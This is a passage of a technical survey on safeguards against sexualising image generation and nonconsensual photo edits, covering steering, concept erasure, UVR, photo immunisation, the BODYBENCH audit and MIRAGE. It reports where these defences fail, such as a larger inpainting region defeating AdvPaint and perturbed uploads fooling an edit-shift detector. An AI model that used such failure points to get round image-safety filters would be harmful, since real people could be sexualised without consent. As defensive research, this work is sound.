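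Suppose that, for one number, the model predicts 0 from the empty prompt and −0.2 from the unsafe description, and that λ = 0.01. If it predicts 0.1 from the user's prompt, there is no correction, because 0.1 is 0.3 above the unsafe prediction, which is more than λ. If it predicts −0.3, which is below the unsafe prediction, then μ is 1, γ is −0.2, and the bracket in the first formula changes from −0.3 to −0.1.

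The rule works as intended here because the unsafe description lowers the number. If it raised the number to 0.2, SLD would correct a neutral prompt with a prediction of 0 but not a prompt with a prediction of 0.3. The correction therefore follows the unsafe concept only loosely. It is also nearly all-or-nothing, because at the medium setting, where s is 1,000, a gap of 0.001 is enough to bring μ to 1.

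Most of the growth over time comes from momentum. SLD adds m · νₜ to γₜ, where ν is a running average of earlier corrections:

νₜ₊₁ = β · νₜ + (1 − β) · γₜ

With the strong setting (m = 0.5 and β = 0.7), if the basic correction stays at 1, the total correction grows to 1.15 at the next step and 1.28 at the one after, and approaches 2. A picture that keeps moving in the same unsafe direction therefore gets a larger correction. SLD also has a warm-up period, during which it builds momentum without changing the picture, so that the composition can settle first.

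The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the sexual I2P prompts. A picture counted as unsafe if NudeNet detected exposed genitalia or if Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images, flagged it.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Unsafe pictures | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 35% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 23% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 14% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 9% | 18.3 |
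| Maximum | 0 | 6% | 18.8 |

Schramowski and colleagues estimate that most of the images still counted as unsafe at the maximum setting are false alarms by Q16. They also report that the weak setting may leave nudity in oil paintings, the medium setting tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the stronger settings produce something more like a dress.

### Removing a direction from an activation

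Steering can also act on activations inside the network. Let h be an activation, u a concept direction of length 1, and a the strength of the correction. The basic edit subtracts some or all of the projection on u:

h′ = h − a(h · u)u

With u = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of the activation (5, 0) on u is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. At a = 1, the edit subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), which leaves (3.2, −2.4). The projection of the new activation on u is 0.

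| Activation | Projection on u | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 3 | (4.1, −1.2) | (3.2, −2.4) | (1.4, −4.8) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) | (4, −3) | (4, −3) |
| (−5, 0) | −3 | (−4.1, 1.2) | (−3.2, 2.4) | (−1.4, 4.8) |

The activation (4, −3) contains none of the concept, so the edit subtracts 0u and leaves it unchanged at any strength. Subtracting a fixed vector, such as 3u, would move it to (2.2, −5.4).

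At a = 2, in the last row, the edit is a reflection, which turns a projection of 3 into −3 but also turns −3 into 3. It could therefore add the concept to an activation that pointed away from it. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this risk by correcting an activation only when its projection is positive.

CASteer uses pairs of prompts, 210 for nudity, to estimate a separate direction for each cross-attention layer and step, and then corrects each image patch individually. With a = 2, it reduced the number of body parts that NudeNet detected from 646 to 7 in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images for the I2P prompts. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 31.3 to 31.1. However, 300 of the 646 detections were bellies and armpits, all of which CASteer removed.

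Without the positive-only rule, the edit is linear, and an operator can build it into the weights at no extra running time:

W′ = (I − a · uuᵀ)W

This version left 12 detections. Once it is in the weights, though, the operator can no longer vary the strength for each request.

### When one direction is enough

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact method for preventing linear classifiers from detecting a concept in a model's activations. It applies the affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that makes the covariance between the activations and the concept's label zero while changing the activations as little as possible on average. After that edit, no linear classifier trained with a standard convex loss can predict the label better than one that always gives the same answer.

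For a yes-or-no concept, let x̄ be the average activation, Σ the covariance matrix, and δ the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. The solution is then

x′ = x − r(x) · δ, where r(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The edit always moves activations along δ, so one direction is enough. Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot for other reasons. Suppose δ = (1, 1), the average is zero, and the first number has a variance of 1. The second number mostly reflects the background and has a variance of 4. For x = (0, 5), r is 1 and LEACE gives (−1, 4). Ordinary projection gives (−2.5, 2.5), a much bigger change to an activation that is mostly background. Averaged over all activations, the squared change is 1.6 for LEACE and 2.5 for projection.

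Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that standard steering with a = 1 is a special case of LEACE, and that the two edits are identical when the activations have zero mean and identity covariance. Otherwise, projection along δ still removes the average difference but changes other content more than necessary.

MidSteer extends the formula to replacing one concept with another:

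x′ = x + r(x) · (c₂ − c₁)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the covariances of the activation with the unwanted concept and its replacement, and r(x) uses c₁ in place of δ. If c₂ is zero, the formula reduces to LEACE. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated these quantities using 1,000 samples for the concepts and 50,000 for the overall covariance.

One test of concept replacement on Stable Diffusion XL turned horses into motorcycles. All the methods did this about equally well, but reflection also damaged images from prompts that already asked for a motorcycle, lowering their CLIP score for "motorcycle" from 70.7 to 52.9, while MidSteer left it at 70.7. In a test that replaced violence with peace, MidSteer's strongest setting cut the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, while standard steering cut it to 20.8. MidSteer's images also differed more from the original model's, with an FID of 134.6 against 122.2 for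 standard steering. The main experiments do not include replacing nudity with clothing, which would be the obvious use for an image editor.

LEACE's guarantee has limits. If unsafe activations lie on both sides of the safe ones, the two groups can have the same average, in which case δ is zero and the edit does nothing. A nonlinear classifier could still separate them, and the later layers of an image generator are nonlinear. Even a linear score can remain useful, because groups with equal averages can still differ in ranking, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. For example, if every safe picture scores 0, while nine unsafe pictures score 1 and a tenth scores −9, both averages are 0, but a random unsafe picture outranks a random safe one 90% of the time.

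### Conditional and nonlinear corrections

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that a single linear edit is too crude for safety. In one of their toy examples, two clusters of unsafe activations have to move inwards and two outwards, so the average shift suits none of them. Their method, Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT), replaces the fixed direction with a small neural network T:

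z′ = z + α · C(z̄) · [T(z̄) − z̄]

The gate C is 1 if the average activation z̄ falls in the region that unsafe examples occupy, and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried several gates, including a box around the unsafe examples and an ellipsoid fitted to their spread. They trained T on matched safe and unsafe prompts to move unsafe activations to their safe counterparts. A second term in the loss penalises any change to activations that are already safe.

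Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) present SafeDIG in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*. SafeDIG uses a sparse autoencoder, in which an encoder turns an activation into a long list of features, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. They trained the autoencoder on differences between the activations for safe and harmful prompts, starting with six categories of harm other than sexual content. They then froze the encoder and adapted only the decoder to sexual content.

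SafeDIG has two ways to correct an activation h. "Blend" mixes it with its reconstruction ĥ, and "Repel" moves it away from ĥ_harm, a reconstruction that uses only the harmful features:

Blend: h′ = (1 − β)h + βĥ

Repel: h′ = h − γ(ĥ_harm − h)

Unlike projection, Repel can change a harmless activation. If no harmful feature is active and the decoder returns zero, the result is (1 + γ)h, a larger version of the original. SafeDIG limits the size of the intervention to protect picture quality.

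The table shows the share of unsafe pictures. CAT's figures cover six kinds of harm, and SafeDIG's cover only sexual prompts. ShieldGemma is an image safety classifier from Google, and Infinity is an autoregressive generator.

| Method | Model | Judge | Before | After | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | Z-Image | ShieldGemma | 33.9% | 7.0% | 0.35 to 0.33 |
| CAT | Infinity | ShieldGemma | 31.7% | 4.8% | 0.33 to 0.32 |
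| SafeDIG | FLUX.1 [dev] | Q16 or NudeNet | 16.5% | 8.0% | – |
| SafeDIG | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Q16 or NudeNet | 29.6% | 16.2% | – |

CAT's advantage over a fixed vector is small on Z-Image. The researchers used the average difference between safe and unsafe activations as the fixed vector and added it with a simple gate. On 230 prompts, this left 22 pictures unsafe (9.6%) at a CLIP score of 0.34, while CAT left 16. When they trained and tested on sexual content alone, the fixed vector left 7.3% of pictures unsafe and CAT left 4.7%, but these percentages imply only about 41 prompts, so the difference is about one picture. On Infinity, CAT left fewer sexual pictures unsafe than the fixed vector, but its CLIP score dropped to 0.22 while the fixed vector's stayed at 0.32. These results don't establish that nudity needs a nonlinear correction.

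CAT needed its gate on Infinity but not on Z-Image, where the best setting had none. Without a gate on Infinity, it left 2.2% of the pictures unsafe but reduced the CLIP score to 0.18, so it was ruining ordinary pictures. On Z-Image, steering only the text encoder left 2.2% of the pictures unsafe, while steering only the image network left 35.7%, slightly more than with no steering. Nearly all of the benefit on Z-Image therefore came from changing how the model represents the prompt. It is unclear how well this would work in an editing model, which takes much of its content from the input photograph.

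SafeDIG roughly halved the rate of sexual pictures, but a user can generate several pictures from one prompt. When ten were generated per sexual prompt, at least one was unsafe for 30.3% of the prompts on FLUX.1 [dev], down from 44.6%, and for 44.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, down from 68.0%. Xue and colleagues report CLIP scores of 26.2 to 27.8 for steering at different layers but omit the unsteered model from that comparison, so the loss of prompt alignment is hard to judge. Protection carried over best to a new kind of harm when they steered the middle layers. Steering the last layers was less reliable, perhaps because the concept is already mixed with visual detail there.

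*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea of a gate to older methods. SLD uses the same unsafe description to detect a problem, construct the correction and decide how long to apply it. This works badly when harmful and harmless content overlap. At each step, the new method measures how well a possible correction matches the unsafe evidence and how much it would damage the rest of the prompt. It then suppresses the unsafe content, applies a more cautious correction, or makes no correction.

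On Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial nudity prompts, this cut SLD's rate of unsafe images from 48.1% to 8.9%. FID improved from 36.5 to 32.7, but the CLIP score fell from 29.3 to 28.7, compared with 31.4 for the unsteered model. SLD therefore reduced prompt alignment more in this test than in its developers' 2022 results, where their CLIP measure barely changed.

### Scoring the emerging picture

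Energy steering needs no concept direction inside the generator. Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, decode the estimated clean latent at each step and have a separate model score the resulting preview. The score ℓ is positive when the preview looks more unsafe than safe, and it gives a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

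If p is above 0.5, the software adds a little fresh noise and moves the latent in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

z ← z − λ∇ℓ

A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and triggers a correction, while a score of −1 gives 0.27 and changes nothing.

The researchers tried two scoring models. With CLIP, ℓ compares the preview's similarity to 17 words for sexual content with its similarity to the names of 100 everyday categories. With InternVL2, a vision-language model, they ask whether the image contains "revealing nudity or sexual content" and subtract the log probability of "no" from that of "yes". An operator can therefore change the rule by editing words, without collecting sensitive pictures.

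The next table shows how many adversarial prompts still produced nudity, according to NudeNet, and how the steering affected ordinary pictures.

| Test | SD 1.4, unsteered | SD 1.4, CLIP | SD 1.4, InternVL2 | SD 3, unsteered | SD 3, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D prompts | 93.4% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 70.1% | 22.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | 74.7% | 10.1% | 1.3% | 62.0% | 21.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion prompts | 95.2% | 15.5% | 11.5% | 63.9% | 13.7% |
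| UnlearnDiffAtk prompts | 67.6% | 21.8% | 7.8% | 57.0% | 17.6% |
| FID | 20.5 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 56.3 |
| CLIP score | 31.5 | 31.5 | 31.2 | 32.0 | 31.3 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the protection reduces image quality only slightly. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, FID nearly doubles, which Tan and colleagues call a slight degradation. They also report that steering sometimes adds a fine texture to the pictures. Generating a picture on Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 4.0 seconds without steering, 6.7 with CLIP and 10.3 with InternVL2, because steering requires calculating both the score and a gradient through the scoring model.

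Projection steering is much faster and can act before the preview is clear enough to judge. Energy steering's correction, however, depends on the emerging picture, so it does not require undressing to be represented the same way in every activation.

### Steering a model that has already lost the concept

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that erasure and steering often do not work better together. They started with Stable Diffusion 1.4 models from which the method DUO had erased nudity to four degrees. They then added either SLD or SAFREE, which moves a prompt's embedding away from a set of unsafe phrases.

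The table gives the share of 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts for which NudeNet detected no nudity in the output. The columns with a learned embedding show results for the remedy Shin and colleagues propose.

| Degree of erasure | DUO alone | With SLD | With SLD and learned embedding | With SAFREE | With SAFREE and learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 89.7% | 94.7% | 100% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
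| Strong | 92.6% | 93.7% | 97.9% | 84.2% | 96.8% |
| Moderate | 71.6% | 71.6% | 99.0% | 68.4% | 95.8% |
| Light | 44.2% | 48.4% | 93.7% | 56.8% | 94.7% |

Their explanation is that the erased model no longer responds to words such as "nudity". SLD subtracts the difference between the model's predictions for those words and for an empty prompt. If erasure has made the two predictions the same, SLD has nothing to subtract. But the model can still produce nudity from other inputs, including adversarial prompts.

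ESD could make the conflict worse. In the example from the erasure section, the original model predicted 0.3 for the concept, while the trained model predicts 0.1 for it and 0.2 for an empty prompt. SLD subtracts the difference between the trained model's two predictions, −0.1, which pushes the picture towards the original concept. This is only a possible explanation for cases where guidance does harm, because Shin and colleagues tested DUO, not ESD.

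The remedy is to find an input that still represents nudity to the erased model. Shin and colleagues generated 77 nude pictures with the original model, added noise to them, and searched for the embedding v that best helps the erased model predict that noise:

v\* = argmin over v of E‖ε − ε(zₜ, v)‖²

They then replaced the unsafe words with v\*. The search takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor and needs harmful pictures. An embedding found for one degree of erasure also worked for the others, so an operator may not have to repeat the search for every version of a model.

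The learned embedding blocks much more nudity, but it also changes the pictures more. Shin and colleagues measured how similar each picture was to the original model's, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the lightly erased model with SLD, the learned embedding lowered similarity from 0.78 to 0.71. The strongly erased model had almost the same results on both measures without any guidance, blocking nudity on 92.6% of the prompts at a similarity of 0.70. The learned embedding does better on the moderately erased model, where it blocked nudity on 99.0% of the prompts at a similarity of 0.63.

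The conflict was weaker for violence. On the lightly erased model, SLD with ordinary words raised the share of safe pictures from 18.7% to 58.0%. An operator that combines the two kinds of safeguard therefore has to test the combination for each concept.

### Correcting an edit instead of refusing it

Steering could let a photo editor carry out the harmless part of a request. If a user asks for a new background and a more revealing outfit, a filter has to refuse both, while a steered editor could change the background and leave the clothes as they were. This is an inference, because the experiments above all used text-to-image generators. For photo editors, researchers have also tried regulating the attention between the instruction and the uploaded photograph.

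If the operator applies projection steering directly to the editor's activations, it repeats the mistakes of an output classifier. It would remove exposure that the photograph already contained. An alternative is to correct only what the instruction adds. With D = H(p, c) − H(p, ∅), the difference between the runs with and without the instruction, the edit becomes

H′ = H(p, c) − a · max(D · u, 0) · u

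The following table applies both versions, with a = 1, to invented amounts of exposure.

| Edit | Photo only | Photo and instruction | After steering the activation | After steering the instruction's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed photo stripped | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Beach photo brightened | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Nude artwork restored | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Clothed photo put in swimwear | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

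Steering the instruction's contribution gives the right result for all four edits, provided u represents only exposure. It needs an extra run of the network at each step if the editor doesn't already make one. Correcting from the first step might also help stop the undressing from building up in the latent, where it would weaken the baseline in later steps. This version appears to have no published test on sexualising edits.

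Energy steering could use the uploaded photograph more simply. The operator would replace ℓ with the edit-shift score of the preview minus a threshold τ:

ℓ = [f(decode(ẑ₀)) − f(x)] · u − τ

The upload x does not change during generation, so subtracting its score does not affect the gradient, and the correction has the same direction as one computed from the preview alone. The subtraction does change when the correction starts and stops. The software would leave the brightened beach photograph alone and would correct the edit of the clothed person only until the added exposure fell below τ.

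A partial correction can still leave a harmful picture. SLD's medium setting tends to turn a nude figure into one in a bikini, and if the upload showed a colleague in office clothes, the bikini picture is still a sexualising edit. The operator would therefore have to compare the finished picture with the upload after steering.

The opposite error, suppressing harmless content, is harder to notice, as it is with erasure. Someone who asks an editor to replace a winter coat with a sleeveless dress might get long sleeves and assume the model misinterpreted the request. Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses SLD to state openly what it suppresses.

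The software already calculates a(h · u) or λ∇ℓ for each steering correction, so it could add up the sizes and report when the total passes a limit. Edits that need only small corrections could go through with a message that the editor had changed the result. Refusing the edit seems better when the corrections are large, because a user who asked to undress someone has no legitimate need for a milder version of the picture.

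## Defences built for editing an uploaded photograph

Nudity in an edited image can come from the instruction or from the uploaded photograph. The erasure and steering methods in the last two sections mostly change how a model responds to words, so they may do little when the nudity comes from the photograph. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* tests five earlier methods in both settings and presents an alternative, the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR).

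### Why text-to-image safeguards transfer badly

For the generation test, the researchers gave FLUX.1 [dev] 854 sexual prompts from I2P and 1,039 adversarial prompts. Without a safeguard, the model produced 207 nude pictures from the I2P prompts and 449 from the adversarial ones. They then used these pictures as reference images for FLUX.1 Kontext. The table shows how many results contained nudity, according to NudeNet.

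| Safeguard | I2P, generation | I2P, editing | Adversarial, generation | Adversarial, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 207 | 175 | 449 | 402 |
| EraseAnything | 86 | 97 | 265 | 400 |
| ESD | 48 | 94 | 193 | 397 |
| SLD | 46 | 69 | 220 | 319 |
| UVR | 40 | 46 | 97 | 151 |

On the adversarial set, ESD more than halved the number of nude pictures in generation but made almost no difference in editing. SLD did best of the older methods in editing, possibly because it computes its correction at every step from the model's predictions, which the photograph has already influenced.

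The researchers' attention measurements suggest why the other methods fail. An editing model keeps using the reference image through most of the process (see the section on early detection), so weakening the model's response to the word "nude" leaves the main source of nudity in place. The measurements average only ten prompts, but the counts in the table are consistent with them.

*ForceForget* (2026), by contrast, reports that its erasure method for text-to-image models also works well in editing. The method modifies the cross-attention layers of older Stable Diffusion models, and its developers say it cannot be applied directly to FLUX. Whether an erasure method carries over to editing may therefore depend on the model's design.

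### How the Unified Visual Safety Regulator works

UVR detects nudity in the picture as it is being generated, whether it came from the prompt or the photograph. To set it up, the operator generates a few nude pictures and uses segmentation software to mark the unclothed parts of the body. For each marked patch, UVR stores the vector that one attention layer outputs at the last step of generation. These vectors are the unsafe anchors. Two pictures gave 29 anchors, and using eight barely improved the results.

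During an edit, UVR takes the vector hᵢ of each output patch from the same layer and compares it with all K anchors:

sᵢ = (1/K) · Σₖ (hᵢ · aₖ) / √D

Here aₖ is an anchor and D is the number of values in each vector. Averaging the products gives the same result as multiplying hᵢ by the average anchor, so sᵢ is, up to a constant factor, the projection of the patch onto a single concept direction. UVR marks a patch as unsafe if sᵢ reaches a threshold, then keeps the connected regions with the highest confidence, drops isolated patches, and adds a border around what remains.

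UVR limits how much information these regions receive from the prompt and the reference image. It multiplies their attention scores by 0.2, or by 0.4 in the border, and slightly raises the scores of output patches outside the region. Attention converts scores into shares by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If an unsafe patch has a score of 4 for a reference patch and 2 for a safe output patch, the reference patch gets a share of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or 88%. UVR changes the scores to 0.8 and 2.1, which reduces that share to 21%. The model then fills the region mostly from its surroundings.

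In text-to-image generation, UVR also replaces most of the information in the unsafe patches with noise during the first steps. The researchers found that this noise matters most in generation, while weakening the attention matters most in editing.

### What the erase rates of 91% and 77% measure

The researchers report an erase rate for UVR of 91% in generation and 77% in editing, but these are percentages of different sets. The first is the share of all 1,039 adversarial prompts that produced a safe picture, including the 57% that did so without UVR. The second appears to be the share of the 207 nude I2P pictures that were safe after editing. The equivalent figure for the adversarial reference images is 66%.

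Compared with the unprotected model, UVR reduced the number of nude results on adversarial inputs by 78% in generation and 62% in editing. It did much better than the other methods, but a third of the adversarial reference images remained nude.

UVR had almost no effect on the quality of harmless edits. On 100 ordinary pairs of pictures and instructions, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its text, was 25.85 with UVR and 25.89 without it. The VQA score, another measure of this match, stayed at about 85.1. For edits of unsafe pictures, it rose from 81.8 to 88.4. Both scores could miss unwanted changes to parts of the photograph that the instruction doesn't mention. In a separate test on ordinary pictures, the step that locates nudity had a false-positive rate of 7%.

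### Clothed photographs are missing from the tests

All the reference images in the nudity tests were already unsafe. The results therefore show how well UVR covers up a nude picture during an edit, but they are not direct evidence about nudification.

UVR might still help there, because it checks the output and weakens the instruction's influence on unsafe patches. But it also weakens the influence of the photograph, which in this case shows the person's clothes. That could make it harder for the editor to keep the person dressed. A test would need reference images of clothed people and instructions to undress them.

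UVR would also make the same mistakes as an output classifier on the four edits discussed earlier. Its anchors come from unclothed body parts, so it would probably let an editor put a clothed colleague in a bikini, and it would alter a nude artwork that a museum only wants to restore. The researchers recommend human oversight or a context-aware check for artistic, medical and journalistic pictures.

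### Immunising a photograph before publication

The owner of a photograph can't control which editor a stranger uses, but can change the photograph before posting it. *SPIN* (2026) defines immunisation as adding a bounded perturbation δ that disrupts later edits while preserving the photograph's appearance. With G as the editor, x as the photograph and c as an instruction, the aim is to

maximise L(G(x + δ, c), G(x, c)), with every value of δ between −ε and ε

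where L measures how much the two edited pictures differ. A common limit is ε = 16/255, which lets a colour value of 100 move anywhere between 84 and 116. The software calculates how each value affects L, moves all of them a small step in the direction that raises it, cuts off anything beyond the limit, and repeats this hundreds of times.

Such small changes can have a large effect because their effects on the result all go in the same direction. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 786,432 colour values in a 512 by 512 pixel picture, and every weight is 0.001 or −0.001. If each value moves by 16/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 49. Random noise of the same strength would typically change it by only 0.06.

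These defences target different parts of the editor. PhotoGuard changes the photograph so that its latent resembles that of another picture, such as a plain grey one. DiffusionGuard, by Choi and colleagues, makes the editor's first noise prediction as wrong as possible. AdvPaint disrupts the attention layers, both those that link the prompt to the picture and those that link parts of the picture to each other. DiffVax trains a separate network to produce a perturbation in one pass, which avoids a slow search for each photograph.

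### The BODYBENCH audit

The developers tested these four methods on harmless edits, such as new backgrounds. Qiwei and colleagues built BODYBENCH to test whether the methods prevent nudification. Its 648 subjects are synthetic clothed adults, so the test exposes no real person. There are three subjects for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four settings. The attacks use inpainting, in which an editor regenerates one region of a photograph and leaves the rest, including the face, unchanged.

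The audit judges each result by three criteria, which together make an attack successful:

- The picture is sexualised. The sexualisation score S is 1 if NudeNet detects nudity and 0 if not, plus a skin-exposure ratio between 0 and 1.
- The picture looks natural, as measured by PickScore, a model trained on people's preferences between pictures.
- The person is recognisable, as measured by the face encoder ArcFace.

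The main result is a defence score, calculated as 1 − S/2, on which a perfect defence scores 1. If NudeNet detects nudity and the exposure ratio is 0.6, S is 1.6 and the defence score is 0.2.

The next table shows the scores when each method protected the photograph against edits to the body. The attacker regenerated exactly the region the defender had assumed in the first column of results, and a larger region in the other two.

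| Protection | Same region | Slightly larger region | Largest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 0.146 | 0.110 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.328 | 0.174 | 0.124 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.206 |
| AdvPaint | 0.951 | 0.739 | 0.283 |
| DiffVax | 0.641 | 0.159 | 0.103 |

Even with an exact match, PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard scored lower than no protection. DiffVax scored higher, but its noise was plainly visible in this configuration. Only AdvPaint gave strong protection, but the photograph's owner would have to know in advance exactly which region an attacker would regenerate.

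Standard inpainting software often enlarges and softens the region to hide the seam, so a mismatch can occur without any attempt at evasion. AdvPaint's 0.283 for the largest region is still better than the 0.110 for an unprotected photograph, but most results at that score are sexualised.

PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint also made faces much harder to recognise, lowering the average similarity from 0.60 to about 0.1 in the exact-match test. Qiwei and colleagues do not count this as protection, because the attacker still has the original photograph and can put the face back.

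Earlier evaluations missed these failures partly because they relied on PSNR and SSIM, pixel measures that barely correlate with the defence score. These evaluations counted a large difference between the protected and unprotected edits as success, but the two edits can differ in pose, colour and background and both still be nude. PickScore had the strongest correlation with the defence score, −0.73, although Qiwei and colleagues warn that it tends to favour sexualised pictures.

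The audit probably overstates how well the defences work. The perturbations sometimes caused the software to undercount bare skin, which raises the defence score. The audit also uses the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model the defences were designed for, and Qiwei and colleagues expect worse results on newer editors. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) supports that expectation. All the immunisation methods it tested tended to protect less well on Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer, than on the older network design the perturbations were computed for.

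### Making a newer editor copy the photograph

DeContext is a method that protects a photograph by stopping a transformer-based editor from attending to it. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Copying as Defense* that this is often the wrong direction.

Each output patch divides its attention between the text, the reference image and the rest of the output, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the reference's share drops to 0, the text's share rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, so the instruction gains influence. When the researchers removed attention to the reference in the early layers of FLUX.1 Kontext, the editor still produced plausible pictures that followed the instruction. When they forced all the attention onto the reference, the editor increasingly reproduced the photograph.

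Their method, Copying-as-Defense (CaD), looks for a perturbation that has this second effect. For each output patch q, let m_q be the share of attention that goes to the reference. CaD minimises the average of

(1 − m_q)²

over the output patches in a few early layers. Squaring the gap for each patch gives extra weight to patches that still attend mostly to something else. In one full-body picture, the face covered only 49 of 1,024 patches, so a method that works on the average share could leave the face nearly unprotected.

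The researchers applied 15 edits to each of 30 BODYBENCH pictures. On the editor Kontext, CaD reduced the share of successful edits from 81.6% to 5.1%, while DeContext reduced it to 24.9%. CaD also reduced directional CLIP similarity, which measures how closely the change follows the instruction, from 0.35 to 0.04. On FIBO Edit, 56.4% of edits still succeeded with CaD, compared with 47.6% with another defence, Diff-PGD.

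These edits changed people's clothes or surroundings but did not include nudification. Abdel Magid and colleagues also assume full access to the editor's weights and did not test whether compression or resizing removes the protection. Their findings are still relevant to UVR, which also weakens attention to the reference. In nudification, that could make the editor less likely to keep the clothes in the photograph, although UVR also weakens the instruction.

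### Blocking only the harmful part of an edit

Ordinary immunisation also spoils harmless edits, so someone who immunises her photograph may be unable to change its background later. *TarPro* (Shen, Quan and colleagues, 2025) is designed to block only the sexual or violent part of an instruction. If someone asks for a hat and nudity, the result should show the same person clothed and wearing a hat.

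Let c_h be an instruction with a harmful part and c_b the same instruction without it. TarPro trains a small network to produce a perturbation that minimises

‖G(x + δ, c_h) − G(x, c_b)‖² + 0.1 · ‖G(x + δ, c_b) − G(x, c_b)‖²

The first term makes the harmful instruction produce the same result as its harmless part. The second keeps harmless edits the same as they would be without protection. TarPro thus tries to remove the harmful part of the edit shift and keep the rest. Steering only the instruction's contribution would have a similar aim, but the operator would have to apply it, whereas TarPro changes the photograph.

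Shen and colleagues trained on 30 harmful and 10 harmless instructions and tested on 100 of each. The table shows the share of harmful requests that produced unsafe pictures. EditShield is another immunisation method.

| Editor | No protection | PhotoGuard | EditShield | TarPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 49.3% | 33.6% | 49.4% | 9.9% |
| MagicBrush | 51.4% | 48.0% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
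| HQ-Edit | 47.4% | 85.3% | 23.7% | 11.1% |

TarPro was the most effective method on all three editors, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, half the limit in BODYBENCH. It also preserved harmless edits best. The structural similarity between harmless edits of protected and unprotected photographs (1 means identical) was 0.88 on InstructPix2Pix but 0.63 on HQ-Edit.

The researchers counted unsafe pictures with a diffusion model's built-in safety checker. The Stable Diffusion checker normally doesn't flag swimwear, so if theirs behaved similarly, the figures provide little evidence about edits that only make clothing more revealing. TarPro also needs the editor's weights, and BODYBENCH did not include it. Since AdvPaint's protection depended heavily on the exact form of the edit, TarPro would need a similar audit before anyone relied on it.

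### Making a commercial service refuse the photograph

Most people who edit photographs use commercial services, whose model weights are secret. In tests on 148 pictures in June 2026, *MIRAGE* found that PhotoGuard and three other methods that target the editing model protected at most 14.2% of pictures on GPT-Image, Gemini or Grok. Its own method aims to get the edit refused rather than spoil it, by making the service's moderation software mistake the photograph for prohibited content.

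MIRAGE uses several open models, including versions of CLIP, as stand-ins for the secret moderation software. With fᵢ as one of n encoders and T as a small set of sexually explicit pictures and phrases, it looks for the perturbation that maximises

Σᵢ (1/|T|) · Σ_y cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(y)), where y runs over T

MIRAGE moves the embedding of an innocent photograph towards sexual content while changing its appearance little. It also applies this objective to small crops, because the encoders shrink large pictures and would otherwise miss fine detail. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, the crops raised Grok's refusal rate from 17% to 75%.

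| Perturbation limit | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 (48 pictures of people) | 50.0% | 16.7% | 22.9% |
| 8/255 (same pictures) | 89.6% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| 16/255 (same pictures) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255 (all 148 pictures) | 100% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

The stronger perturbations leave visible traces, so an owner has to accept a worse-looking picture to get more protection. Protecting one picture took about 15 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. The protection survived ordinary compression and resizing in all cases, but a simulated social-media crop with sharpening reduced the refusal rates to 73–77%.

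Because the refusal does not depend on the instruction, MIRAGE should also stop requests for swimwear or a suggestive pose, which many nudity detectors miss. But it also stops the owner's harmless edits, and other moderation software, such as that of the social network where she posts the picture, might flag it. The protection can disappear without warning when a service changes its filters, and the researchers saw Grok's behaviour fluctuate during June. MIRAGE doesn't work on an editor that runs locally without a filter. In preliminary examples, adding PhotoGuard's objective also degraded one local model's edits, but the owner would have to know which model to target.

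MIRAGE could also interfere with a detector based on the edit shift, although there appears to be no published test of the two together. In the earlier example with a clean concept direction, putting a clothed person in swimwear raised the exposure score from 1 to 4, a shift of 3, and the detector blocked shifts of 2 or more. If the perturbation has already raised the upload's score to 3, the shift is only 1 and the detector allows the edit. A service could avoid this by also refusing uploads that look sexual on their own, but it would then refuse the museum's scanned nude too.

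## How the defences hold up against deliberate evasion

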